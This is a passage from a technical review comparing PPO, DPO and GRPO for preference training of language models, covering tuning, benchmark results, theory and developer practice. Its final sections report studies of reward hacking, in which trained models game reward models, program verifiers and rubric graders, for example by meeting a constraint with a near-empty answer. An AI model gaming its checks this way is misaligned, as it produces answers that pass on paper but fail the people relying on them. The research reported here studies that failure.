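| KL coefficient, β | 0.05, or 0.0325 with a 70B reward model | 0.1 |
| λ for advantages | 0.95 | 1 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Passes through the prompts | 1 | 5 for dialogue, 16 for code |
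| Reference policy | Fixed | Moving |
| Special treatment of rewards | Large penalty, such as −10, if a response is cut off | Scores clipped at 20 |

PPO's other settings include the clipping range, the critic's learning rate or loss weight, the maximum response length and the critic's starting weights. DPO has β, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the choice of reference policy.

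The two studies' PPO learning rates differ by a factor of ten, so neither study's settings are a safe default for a new project. Ivison and colleagues found that more than one pass through the prompts gave no improvement and sometimes made training collapse. Xu and colleagues made 16 passes on code and kept the checkpoint with the best validation results. One possible reason more passes were useful on code is that unit tests apply the same check throughout training, whereas a learned reward model may become unreliable as the policy changes.

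Ivison and colleagues' standard configuration also takes only one training step per batch. The policy being trained is then the one that wrote the responses, so the probability ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. Their successful PPO runs were in practice an ordinary policy gradient with a critic. When they trained on each batch several times, as the original algorithm allows, training became unstable.

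#### Changing the reward

A developer can replace PPO's reward function without changing the algorithm, but the old settings may not suit the new reward, partly because the effect of the KL coefficient β depends on the reward's scale. For pass-or-fail tests, Xu and colleagues used a reward of 10 with β = 0.1, which has the same optimum as a reward of 1 with β = 0.01.

Advantage normalisation only partly corrects for differences in reward scale. It keeps updates similar in size, which may explain why Ivison and colleagues found PPO robust to reward models with very different score ranges. But PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalising, so a larger reward still reduces the penalty's relative weight.

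The reliability of the reward also affects how hard PPO is to tune. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, lowering β caused large drops in average performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was more robust and did better at a lower β. It used more memory but was easier to tune.

A new reward can also change:

- the batch size, if fewer responses succeed
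- the critic's starting weights, because a unit test provides no reward model to copy
- λ, if the new task needs long chains of reasoning, where standard critics have failed
- the best time to stop

Ivison and colleagues illustrate the problem of when to stop training with a run of three passes. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, kept rising, but its ability to follow precise instructions peaked halfway through the first pass and its school mathematics score at the end of that pass. A developer who watched only AlpacaEval 2 would have trained for too long.

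### Where DPO goes wrong

DPO is easier to tune than PPO mainly because each run takes less time. Ivison and colleagues tried three values of β and three learning rates in pilot experiments. Testing all nine combinations at full length would take 81 hours, about as long as one standard PPO run with its reward model.

Xu and colleagues found DPO less sensitive to β than PPO over the small range they tested. When they raised β from 0.1 to 0.2 on dialogue, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.629, while DPO's fell from 0.611 to 0.597. On APPS, DPO stayed between 12.0% and 12.6% as β went from 0.05 to 0.2. DPO may still be sensitive to β over a wider range. Ivison and colleagues searched values from 0.001 to 0.1 and chose 0.01, a tenth of the value that Xu and colleagues used.

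DPO's learning rate and number of steps also matter, because hard labels set no finite target for the reward gap. Ivison and colleagues made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.0000005, while Afanasyev and Iov made only one at the same rate, so runs with the same learning rate can still differ considerably in how much training they do.

#### Falling probabilities

DPO can make the preferred response less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and that of the rejected response by 18. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.24, even though the preferred response has become about 150 times less likely.

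This can happen when the two responses are similar, because making one less likely also affects the words and patterns they share. Afanasyev and Iov warn that rejected responses often contain correct grammar and valid reasoning, which the model may unlearn.

Raheja and Pochhi attribute the problem to an imbalance in DPO's gradient. The gradients for the two responses' probabilities are unequal because each is divided by the probability of its response. In the running example, A has a probability of 0.5 and C has 0.2, so the gradient for C is 2.5 times as large. Raheja and Pochhi incorrectly say that the gradient is larger for the rejected response's *log-probability*, but the gradients for the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite. The gradients for the probabilities measure how strongly the loss responds to each one, but how far the probabilities move also depends on the network.

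SLIME, Afanasyev and Iov's alternative to DPO, adds a supervised loss that makes the preferred response more likely. It also discourages very low probabilities for the tokens of the rejected response. For a token t, this second penalty is

$$\lambda_l\,\big[\mathrm{softplus}\big(-\log\pi_\theta(t) - \delta\big)\big]^{p}, \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(z)=\log(1+e^z)$$

With the paper's values of δ = 1.25 and p = 2.5, the penalty before multiplication by λ_l is 0.04 for a token with a probability of 90% and 21 for one with a probability of 1%. A third term separates the two responses but becomes zero once the gap between them is large enough.

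The SLIME paper reports better results for SLIME than for DPO and SimPO on recent Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. However, SLIME has eight settings of its own, which makes it less simple than DPO. All the runs used a random seed of 0, so they are repeatable but don't show whether the advantage would hold with a different seed.

#### Length bias

DPO often makes responses longer. Raheja and Pochhi trace this to people and reward models that prefer longer responses even when the quality is the same. The DPO loss can strengthen the effect because it sums log-probabilities over tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, the total rises by 3 for a 300-token response and by 1 for a 100-token response. Small changes in style can therefore produce a large reward gap when the preferred response is longer.

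PPO is also prone to length bias, because it can learn a preference for longer responses from the reward model. A developer can correct this in PPO by subtracting a length penalty from the score, but correcting it in DPO requires balancing the lengths in the dataset or changing the loss, as SimPO does by averaging log-probabilities over tokens.

#### Sensitivity to the data

Some of DPO's tuning happens before training, in the choice of data and reference policy. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on safety preferences, starting from a general instruction-following model. With DPO, only 55.4% of responses were safe. First fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO's rate to 71.8% and PPO's from 99.5% to 99.6%.

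Removing pairs with two unsafe responses then raised DPO's safety rate to 80.8%. Also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86.

This filtering also affected PPO. Removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised its helpfulness score from 1.69 to 5.88, but then removing those in which both were safe lowered it to −8.04. The reward model had learned only about safety, so refusing to answer was always a good choice. A smaller dialogue dataset lowered PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544, close to the supervised model's 0.532.

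These failures can be harder to spot in DPO because it generates no text during training. PPO produces new responses in every batch, so a developer can see them become very short or meaningless. With DPO, the developer has to pause training to sample from the model, or at least track the probability of the preferred responses separately from the loss.

### Variation between runs

DPO's results seem to depend less on the random seed than PPO's. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds and compared the weight changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was at least 0.998 for DPO and between 0.87 and 0.93 for PPO.

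A large difference is unsurprising, because the seed can change the order of the stored pairs in DPO, but in PPO it also changes which responses the model writes and therefore trains on. Liang and colleagues suggest that PPO's sensitivity to reward noise also contributes.

The gap between DPO and PPO was much larger when the effect of a particular goal was isolated. One model was trained to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, and the second model's weights were subtracted from the first's. Across seeds, the resulting directions had a similarity of 0.999 for DPO and only 0.257 for PPO. Much of what PPO changed consistently across seeds was probably the same for both goals, so the subtraction removed it and left mostly random variation.

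DPO will reproduce a flaw in its dataset on every run, so similar weights don't guarantee a good model. Models with different weights can also behave similarly. The experiment is still a reason to repeat PPO runs, which makes PPO's compute disadvantage larger than it appears in a comparison of single runs.

### Findings that still apply in 2026

Ivison and colleagues' run times are the least likely to apply today because they depend on old hardware and a slow way of generating responses. Liang and colleagues' more recent times still show a large gap between PPO and DPO, but they come from more complicated PPO methods. DPO has continued to need little compute. Afanasyev and Iov report 1.25 hours per model on eight H100 GPUs, using LoRA and TRL, an open-source training library. That is 10 GPU-hours, but they also report a total of 30, so the 1.25 hours may cover only one stage.

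The memory calculation still holds for developers who use Adam with the precision assumed above. Faster software also will not stop DPO's probabilities from falling, because the loss causes the fall.

Many newer methods now include advantage normalisation. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within each group of responses, a version of the technique that fixed Xu and colleagues' basic PPO. GRPO also has no critic, which removes a source of instability and almost half of PPO's memory use. But it has to generate several responses to every prompt, and generation is the slowest part of training. It also still needs tuning. In Lian's experiments, larger groups made GRPO and DAPO more stable and more accurate, but neither raising nor lowering the KL coefficient consistently improved results.

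## Which does better on the same preference data, and what do developers use?

PPO usually does slightly better than DPO when both use the same preference pairs, but the choice of pairs affects the result more than the choice of method. PPO's ability to use any score as a reward gives it no direct advantage here, because its reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO trains on. PPO can still benefit from the new responses it generates during training, from the reward model itself and from unlabelled prompts. Many developers use both kinds of method, with DPO for general preferences and reinforcement learning for tasks that a program can check.

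### Five datasets, one starting model

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-following version of Llama 2, and trained it separately with PPO and DPO on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO, and PPO took its prompts from the same dataset. Each score is an average over six categories, which cover 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

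| Dataset | Source of preferences | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Web votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteer users | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Synthetic | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The paper reports that this difference is statistically significant, and a paired t-test on the five averages gives a p-value of about 0.04. But the paper gives two figures for its standard PPO run on UltraFeedback, and they differ by half a point, which is only a little less than PPO's average lead.

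The differences between categories are larger, and some depend heavily on a single dataset.

| Category | PPO minus DPO, average | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.6 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.7 to +12.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | −1.0 to +5.4 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 | −1.1 to +1.6 |
| Factuality | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to +2.2 |

PPO's advantage in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their choices lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score averaged 0.2 points below DPO's. Nectar accounts for most of PPO's gain over DPO in reasoning and much of its loss in truthfulness.

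Coding was the only skill on which PPO beat DPO on all five datasets. The starting model scored 45.1 on coding, the PPO models averaged 46.4 and the DPO models averaged 43.5. More than half of PPO's lead therefore comes from DPO making the model worse at coding, which most of the preference pairs had little to do with.

The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics and logic questions, even when given no examples of this. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this may explain the gain in reasoning.

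The same team trained DPO models on 14 datasets, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread more than ten times PPO's average lead over DPO. The number of preference pairs was a poor guide to the score. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, gave 58.0, almost the same as the 58.1 from HH-RLHF, which has 158,530.

How the labels were made mattered more. UltraFeedback contains an overall score for each response and separate ratings for different qualities. Choosing the better response by its overall score gave 60.3, while averaging the separate ratings gave 61.0. This 0.7-point gain equals PPO's average advantage over DPO, so developers using DPO can still benefit from detailed ratings by using them to choose better pairs.

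### Larger reward models and unlabelled prompts

PPO lets the developer change the reward model and the prompts without collecting more human labels. Ivison and colleagues first replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. To test the two, they had the starting model write 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one that each reward model scored highest. This raised the average score by 5.8 points with the smaller reward model and 10.3 with the larger.

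That improvement led to only a small gain after PPO training, with the average rising from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. A reward model that is better at picking good responses from a fixed set is therefore not necessarily much better for training a policy.

The prompts made a bigger difference on mathematics. When the team used PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and questions from GSM8K's training set, accuracy rose from the starting model's 46% to 62%. PPO needed only the questions, while ordinary DPO would have needed two responses to each question and a label for the better one. Iterative DPO, however, could have produced these labelled pairs using the same reward model.

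This approach depends on the reward model being reliable for the new prompts. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback's own. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix also lowered the average for Tülu 2, from 62.8 to 62.4.

The team repeated the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper's text describes DPO as better on Llama 3, but its results table shows the reverse. With the mixed prompts, PPO's score fell to 58.9, below the 61.3 of the supervised model it started from.

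### Dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for PPO on dialogue. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses. PPO won 42% of comparisons with DPO, lost 30% and tied 28%. Against iterative DPO, it won 36%, lost 28% and tied 36%. With ties excluded, PPO won 58% of comparisons with DPO and 56% with iterative DPO.

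The gap was smaller when GPT-4 instead compared each model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. PPO won 57% of those comparisons, and DPO and iterative DPO each won 55%. Xu and colleagues used large batches and a moving reference policy for PPO, so these results are for a carefully tuned PPO.

Their safety experiments used SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and safety separately. When both responses were safe, the team preferred the more helpful one; otherwise it preferred the safer one. In the main results for Llama 2, PPO, DPO and iterative DPO all gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but only PPO had a positive helpfulness score.

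However, the comparison with DPO is unfair, because the DPO model in those results trained only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, while PPO trained on all the pairs. That filtering removed every pair labelled for helpfulness. As the previous section described, PPO's helpfulness was also ruined when it trained on the filtered pairs.

In a fairer comparison that removed only the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, both methods had positive helpfulness scores. PPO's score was still higher, and DPO's remaining weakness was safety.

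Iterative DPO, with a learned reward model as the labeller, raised the share of safe responses to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. Helpfulness stayed close to −3 through all four rounds, so training on fresh responses did not give DPO the balance of safety and helpfulness that PPO achieved, and the experiment doesn't show why.

### Why might a separate reward model help?

It is puzzling that a reward model trained on the same pairs helps at all. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that processing data can't add information to the data. A reward model can lose some of the information in the pairs, but neither it nor sampling more responses from the policy can create new human preferences.

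Under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then maximising the KL-regularised objective provably gives the same policy as DPO, however few pairs the dataset contains. The reward model must be able to represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, the policy class must contain the solution, and training must find the exact optimum.

They nevertheless found a gap between online and offline DPO when they trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same supervised model as DPO and learned from the same preference pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model chose the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to those from offline DPO. One round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new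 human labels.

Both versions used the DPO loss, so PPO's update can't explain the difference. More data doesn't seem to explain it either, because nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed the results.

Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A neural network may need fewer examples to learn a simple reward than to learn the complicated policy that maximises it. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO, which learns the policy directly, has to search all policies.

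Some evidence suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size, and larger ones did no better. Standard reward models also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't measure how complicated the optimal policy is.

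#### How much of the gap comes from the reward model?

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tried to separate the reward model's contribution from that of fresh responses. The researchers relabelled HH-RLHF with a reward model that they treated as the truth, so they knew the correct preference probability for every pair. A second reward model, trained on these labels, estimated the probabilities better than DPO's implicit reward, though both started from the same supervised model.

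They then used the second reward model's probabilities as soft labels for the original pairs. Their method, DP3O, mixes these soft labels with the original hard labels and generates no new responses. The table gives the average of two win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, one against the base model and one against the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | Accurate labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped | Training time (hours) |
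|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

With accurate labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Iterative DPO is still 4.7 points ahead of DP3O, though the paper describes the two as comparable. This remaining lead probably comes from training on fresh responses. Soft labels from a DPO model's implicit reward worked worse than soft labels from the separate reward model, so softening the labels doesn't explain the whole gain.

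Iterative DPO depends heavily on an accurate reward model. When 45% of the labels were flipped, the reward model chose bad pairs in each round, and iterative DPO ended up far behind offline DPO. DP3O was less affected because a poor reward model tends to give probabilities near 50%, which have little effect on training, whereas iterative DPO turns even a slight preference into a hard label.

A separate reward model is less prone to memorising noisy labels than DPO's implicit reward. When Zhang and colleagues trained both on randomly flipped labels, the implicit reward could memorise them completely, while the separate reward model's accuracy stayed at chance. The implicit reward adds up a prediction for every token, which gives it many more ways to fit an accidental pattern.

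### When should each method win?

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that can't represent the right answer. It compares DPO with *two-stage RLHF*, which fits a reward model and then finds the best policy for it. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which method does better depends on which network, the reward model or the policy, is too limited.

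| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

In the second row, DPO has the weakness described earlier. When the policy is limited, the version that best fits the preferences may not score best. Shi and colleagues show that collecting fresh pairs doesn't always fix this.

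To illustrate the third row with the running example, suppose the reward model must give B and C the same reward, while the policy can set a separate probability for each response. The true rewards for A, B and C are 1.0, 0.9 and 0. If the pairs come from the reference policy, A beats the other two 61% of the time on average, so the reward model puts A 0.44 above both. At β = 0.5, the best policy for that learned reward gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.71, 0.18 and 0.12, and scores 0.821 on the true objective. DPO can reach the optimal policy for the true rewards, which has probabilities of 0.647, 0.318 and 0.035 and scores 0.871.

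Neither network is likely to be perfect for a real language task, so the last row is the most realistic. The theory predicts no consistent winner in that case, but it does suggest that PPO should benefit from a better reward model. Ivison and colleagues' results fit that prediction, although the benefit was mostly limited to mathematics.

Shi and colleagues checked their predictions on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. DPO did better when they left the policy unrestricted and trained only the last part of the reward model. These experiments confirm the direction of the effects but don't show how large they would be in larger models.

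#### Rewards that depend on few features

With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even when both networks can represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues prove this for rewards that are *sparse* in the statistical sense, meaning that only a few features of the response affect the reward. *Sparse* here does not mean that rewards arrive late or that few responses earn them.

The reason is that the policy has to learn more than the reward. It writes one token at a time, so the probability of each token must reflect what is likely to follow. Writing s_t for the prompt and the tokens so far, the optimal policy is

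$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(s_t,y_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

For the last token, q* is the reward of the finished response. For an earlier token, it is a soft average of the q* values of the tokens that could come next, weighted by how often the reference policy would choose them:

$$q^*(s_t,y_t) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(s_{t+1},y_{t+1})}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

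A simple reward can require a complicated policy. Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer ends with a polite closing. A reward model only has to recognise that closing, but the policy also has to learn how likely each opening is to lead to one, and that likelihood may depend on many features of the text.

Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward of the first token depends on k of its d features. With n preference pairs, the errors in the learned rewards satisfy

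$$\text{reward model: at most about } \sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least about } \frac{d}{n}$$

These bounds separate the two methods only when n is smaller than about d²/(k log d). With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, that is about 14,000 pairs, ignoring constants. Above that, the lower bound for DPO falls below the upper bound for the reward model, so the theorem no longer shows that DPO is worse. The proof also uses a reward model with a penalty that favours sparse solutions, which standard reward models don't have.

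In the GPT-2 experiments, ordinary reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of training pairs fell from 9,000 to 1,000. This supports the general argument, but not the exact rates.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) gives earlier bounds in which the better method also depends on the amount of data. For linear rewards, the statistical error is about √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of features in the reward model and the policy. DPO's error falls faster as data accumulate. If both have 1,000 features and β = 0.1, the two errors are equal at n = 100,000 pairs, again ignoring constants. If the true reward isn't linear, RLHF also has an error that more data can't remove.

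Both analyses describe models much simpler than real ones, so their thresholds aren't practical cut-offs. The analyses do give a reason to expect a separate reward model to help most when labelled pairs are scarce and the preference is easy to judge.

### What developers use

OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, and Xu and colleagues say ChatGPT and Claude were also trained with it. Developers of open models turned to DPO soon after its publication. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the well-performing models trained with DPO.

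According to its 2024 technical report, Meta also chose DPO for Llama 3 because DPO needed less compute than on-policy methods such as PPO for large models and performed better in Meta's tests, especially on following instructions. This is evidence that PPO isn't always better when a developer has enough resources, though Meta didn't publish a controlled comparison like Ivison and colleagues'.

Llama 3's training also differed from running DPO on a fixed public dataset. Meta ran six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using new human comparisons of responses from its latest models. It also trained a reward model to choose good responses for the supervised stage. Because the process included both a reward model and DPO, Swamy and colleagues count Llama 3 among the models trained in two stages with a reward model, while Lambert counts it as a DPO model.

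The Allen Institute for AI, where most of Ivison's team worked, used both methods to train Tülu 3 in 2024. After supervised fine-tuning, it trained the model with DPO on preference pairs, then with PPO on verifiable rewards from mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check. This approach uses DPO for comparison data and PPO where an absolute score is available.

The institute soon replaced PPO with GRPO in this last stage for Tülu 3.1, an updated 8-billion-parameter model released in 2025. Olmo 3, released later that year, kept the sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and used a modified form of GRPO for the final stage. Many of its DPO pairs contrasted a response from a large model with one from a much smaller model, so they needed no human labels.

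Swamy and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models trained to reason at length, also learned through on-policy reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used GRPO for R1, as it had for DeepSeek-V3. GRPO suits these tasks because a program can mark several answers to the same question with little compute. GRPO, which accepts the same rewards as PPO, has therefore replaced some use of PPO, as DPO has. The results for VC-PPO and VAPO on competition mathematics suggest that a well-trained critic can still be worth having.

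Developers also still use DPO for some tasks where online training is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent that does research over many steps. Its developers had a supervised model attempt each task several times, then paired the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest-scoring ones. They kept only the pairs in which the preferred attempt scored strictly higher, which left about 21,000 for DPO.

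## Does a free choice of reward make it easier to game?

A free choice of reward makes gaming easier because the developer can choose a bad score, and PPO trains the model to produce responses that score well whether or not they are good. Using preference pairs doesn't remove the danger. DPO also makes a model worse when training goes too far, and it gives the developer fewer chances to correct the problem during training.

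The score used in training is usually a *proxy* for what the developer wants. *Reward hacking* means that the policy raises the proxy in ways that harm the real goal. *Over-optimisation* is a common form of it, in which training on an imperfect reward first improves the model and then makes it worse.

Suppose that D, the rare fourth response in the running example, is worthless and scores 2.0 only because of a bug. The reference policy writes D once in 1,000 attempts, but at β = 0.1 the optimal policy for the faulty reward gives it a probability of 0.97. If every prompt has the same bug, a batch of 512 responses has a 40% chance of containing a D. Once a batch contains one, PPO makes D more likely, so later batches contain more of them. If people labelled the pairs, they would mark D as worse than A, and DPO would learn to avoid it. But if the faulty reward function labelled the pairs, DPO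 would learn to favour D too. So using pairs helps only when the labeller is more reliable than the score.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a policy on a proxy's score, and took the gold model's score as the measure of true quality. The proxy score kept rising during training, but the gold score rose and then fell.

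If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score roughly follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and R returns to zero when d is e times as large. If the formula holds that far, the policy loses all its improvement by the time its KL divergence is 7.4 times the value at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the peak came later and was higher. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion.

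Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on PPO's other settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that the best KL limit must depend on how many comparisons the proxy was trained on.

These experiments show the danger of optimising a proxy, but not of choosing rewards freely, since the proxies were trained on comparisons like those DPO uses. Sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score also led to over-optimisation, so PPO wasn't the only cause. The gold score rose higher with PPO than with sampling before it declined.

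### Gaming programs and rubrics

Rewards computed by programs test the argument more directly. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied requests with added constraints, such as including exactly five numbers. A program can check the constraint but not whether the response answers the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro met that constraint with little more than "No. 0 1 2 3 4." Judges gave this response 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

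Training on the check made such failures more common. Across five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, GRPO raised the average constraint score from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Yoon and colleagues saw the same pattern in three published pairs of Olmo 3 models, where the version trained with verifiable rewards satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers than the DPO version. The Olmo 3 pairs don't allow a fair comparison of the two methods, because the reinforcement learning came after DPO and included other tasks.

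Some researchers argue that training can tolerate a noisy verifier, while others report that it amplifies the verifier's mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Its experiments kept the rate of wrongly accepted answers fixed and varied the number of prompts for which the verifier accepted the same wrong answer. The model exploited that answer more when more prompts shared it, at every learning rate where training converged. When prompts share a loophole, each success reinforces the same behaviour, whereas learning a loophole specific to one prompt doesn't help with the others. Judging the risk therefore requires knowing whether a verifier's errors follow a pattern, as well as how often they occur.

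The direction of the errors also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks where a program could calculate the exact reward for every response. Training with an over-generous verifier instead of the exact reward lowered the true reward in every replication run, and the drop was statistically significant in most of them.

Rubrics add two sources of error, since the grader can misapply the written criteria and the criteria can omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. At regular checkpoints, they measured how often three frontier models all rejected a criterion that the training grader had newly marked as satisfied.

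| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Much of what the model appeared to learn from the weak grader was the grader's mistakes. A typical mistake was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

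Using a better grader didn't fix the problems with the rubric. After medical training with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for penalising errors or unwanted content. The trained model's responses were more complete but also less accurate and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, and their judges are also language models, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

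Another weakness, identified in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is that easy criteria can make up for a failure on a critical one. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for a correct diagnosis and 1 point for each of four presentation criteria. A wrong diagnosis that meets all four presentation criteria scores 4 out of 7, while a correct one that meets none of them scores 3.

The GRPO results also support the argument against PPO, because both methods learn from responses the model generates during training. But neither Yoon's team nor Mahmoud's trained DPO on pairs labelled by the same faulty checker, so their results don't show how much of the damage DPO would have avoided.

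### DPO over-optimises too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method with a different loss, at seven values of β. As the policies moved further from the reference, GPT-4's preference for their summaries first rose and then fell. When β allowed a large KL divergence, performance peaked after only a quarter of the data.

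IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO, and the largest model was less prone than the smallest. Correcting for length, an easily exploited feature, did not remove the decline. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as their formula. The evidence for a shared rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for a shared formula.

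The developer also gets little warning. Rafailov and colleagues found that a DPO model's win rate had almost no relationship to its training loss or to how accurately its implicit reward predicted preferences. To find where the win rate peaks, the developer therefore has to generate responses and judge them, which ordinary DPO doesn't do during training.

They attribute the problem in DPO to the gap in the loss described earlier, which lets probability move to responses that nobody has judged. The usual explanation for PPO is instead that the policy writes unfamiliar responses, which the reward model may score too highly.

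### Are PPO's solutions a subset of DPO's?

Xu and colleagues formalise this weakness in their Theorem 4.1. They compare the policies that minimise the DPO loss with those that PPO would reach by fitting a reward model to the same pairs and fully maximising the KL-regularised objective. They claim that PPO's solutions are a *proper subset* of DPO's, meaning that DPO allows every PPO solution and others.

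The first half of the proof shows that DPO can also reach any solution PPO finds by exploiting the fitted reward model. Putting a policy's implicit reward into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, so the two losses have the same minimum. If PPO finds the optimal policy for a fitted reward model, that policy's implicit reward equals the fitted reward plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels within each pair of responses, so the policy also minimises the DPO loss.

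For the second half, Xu and colleagues use an example with three responses and a single comparison, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂.

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

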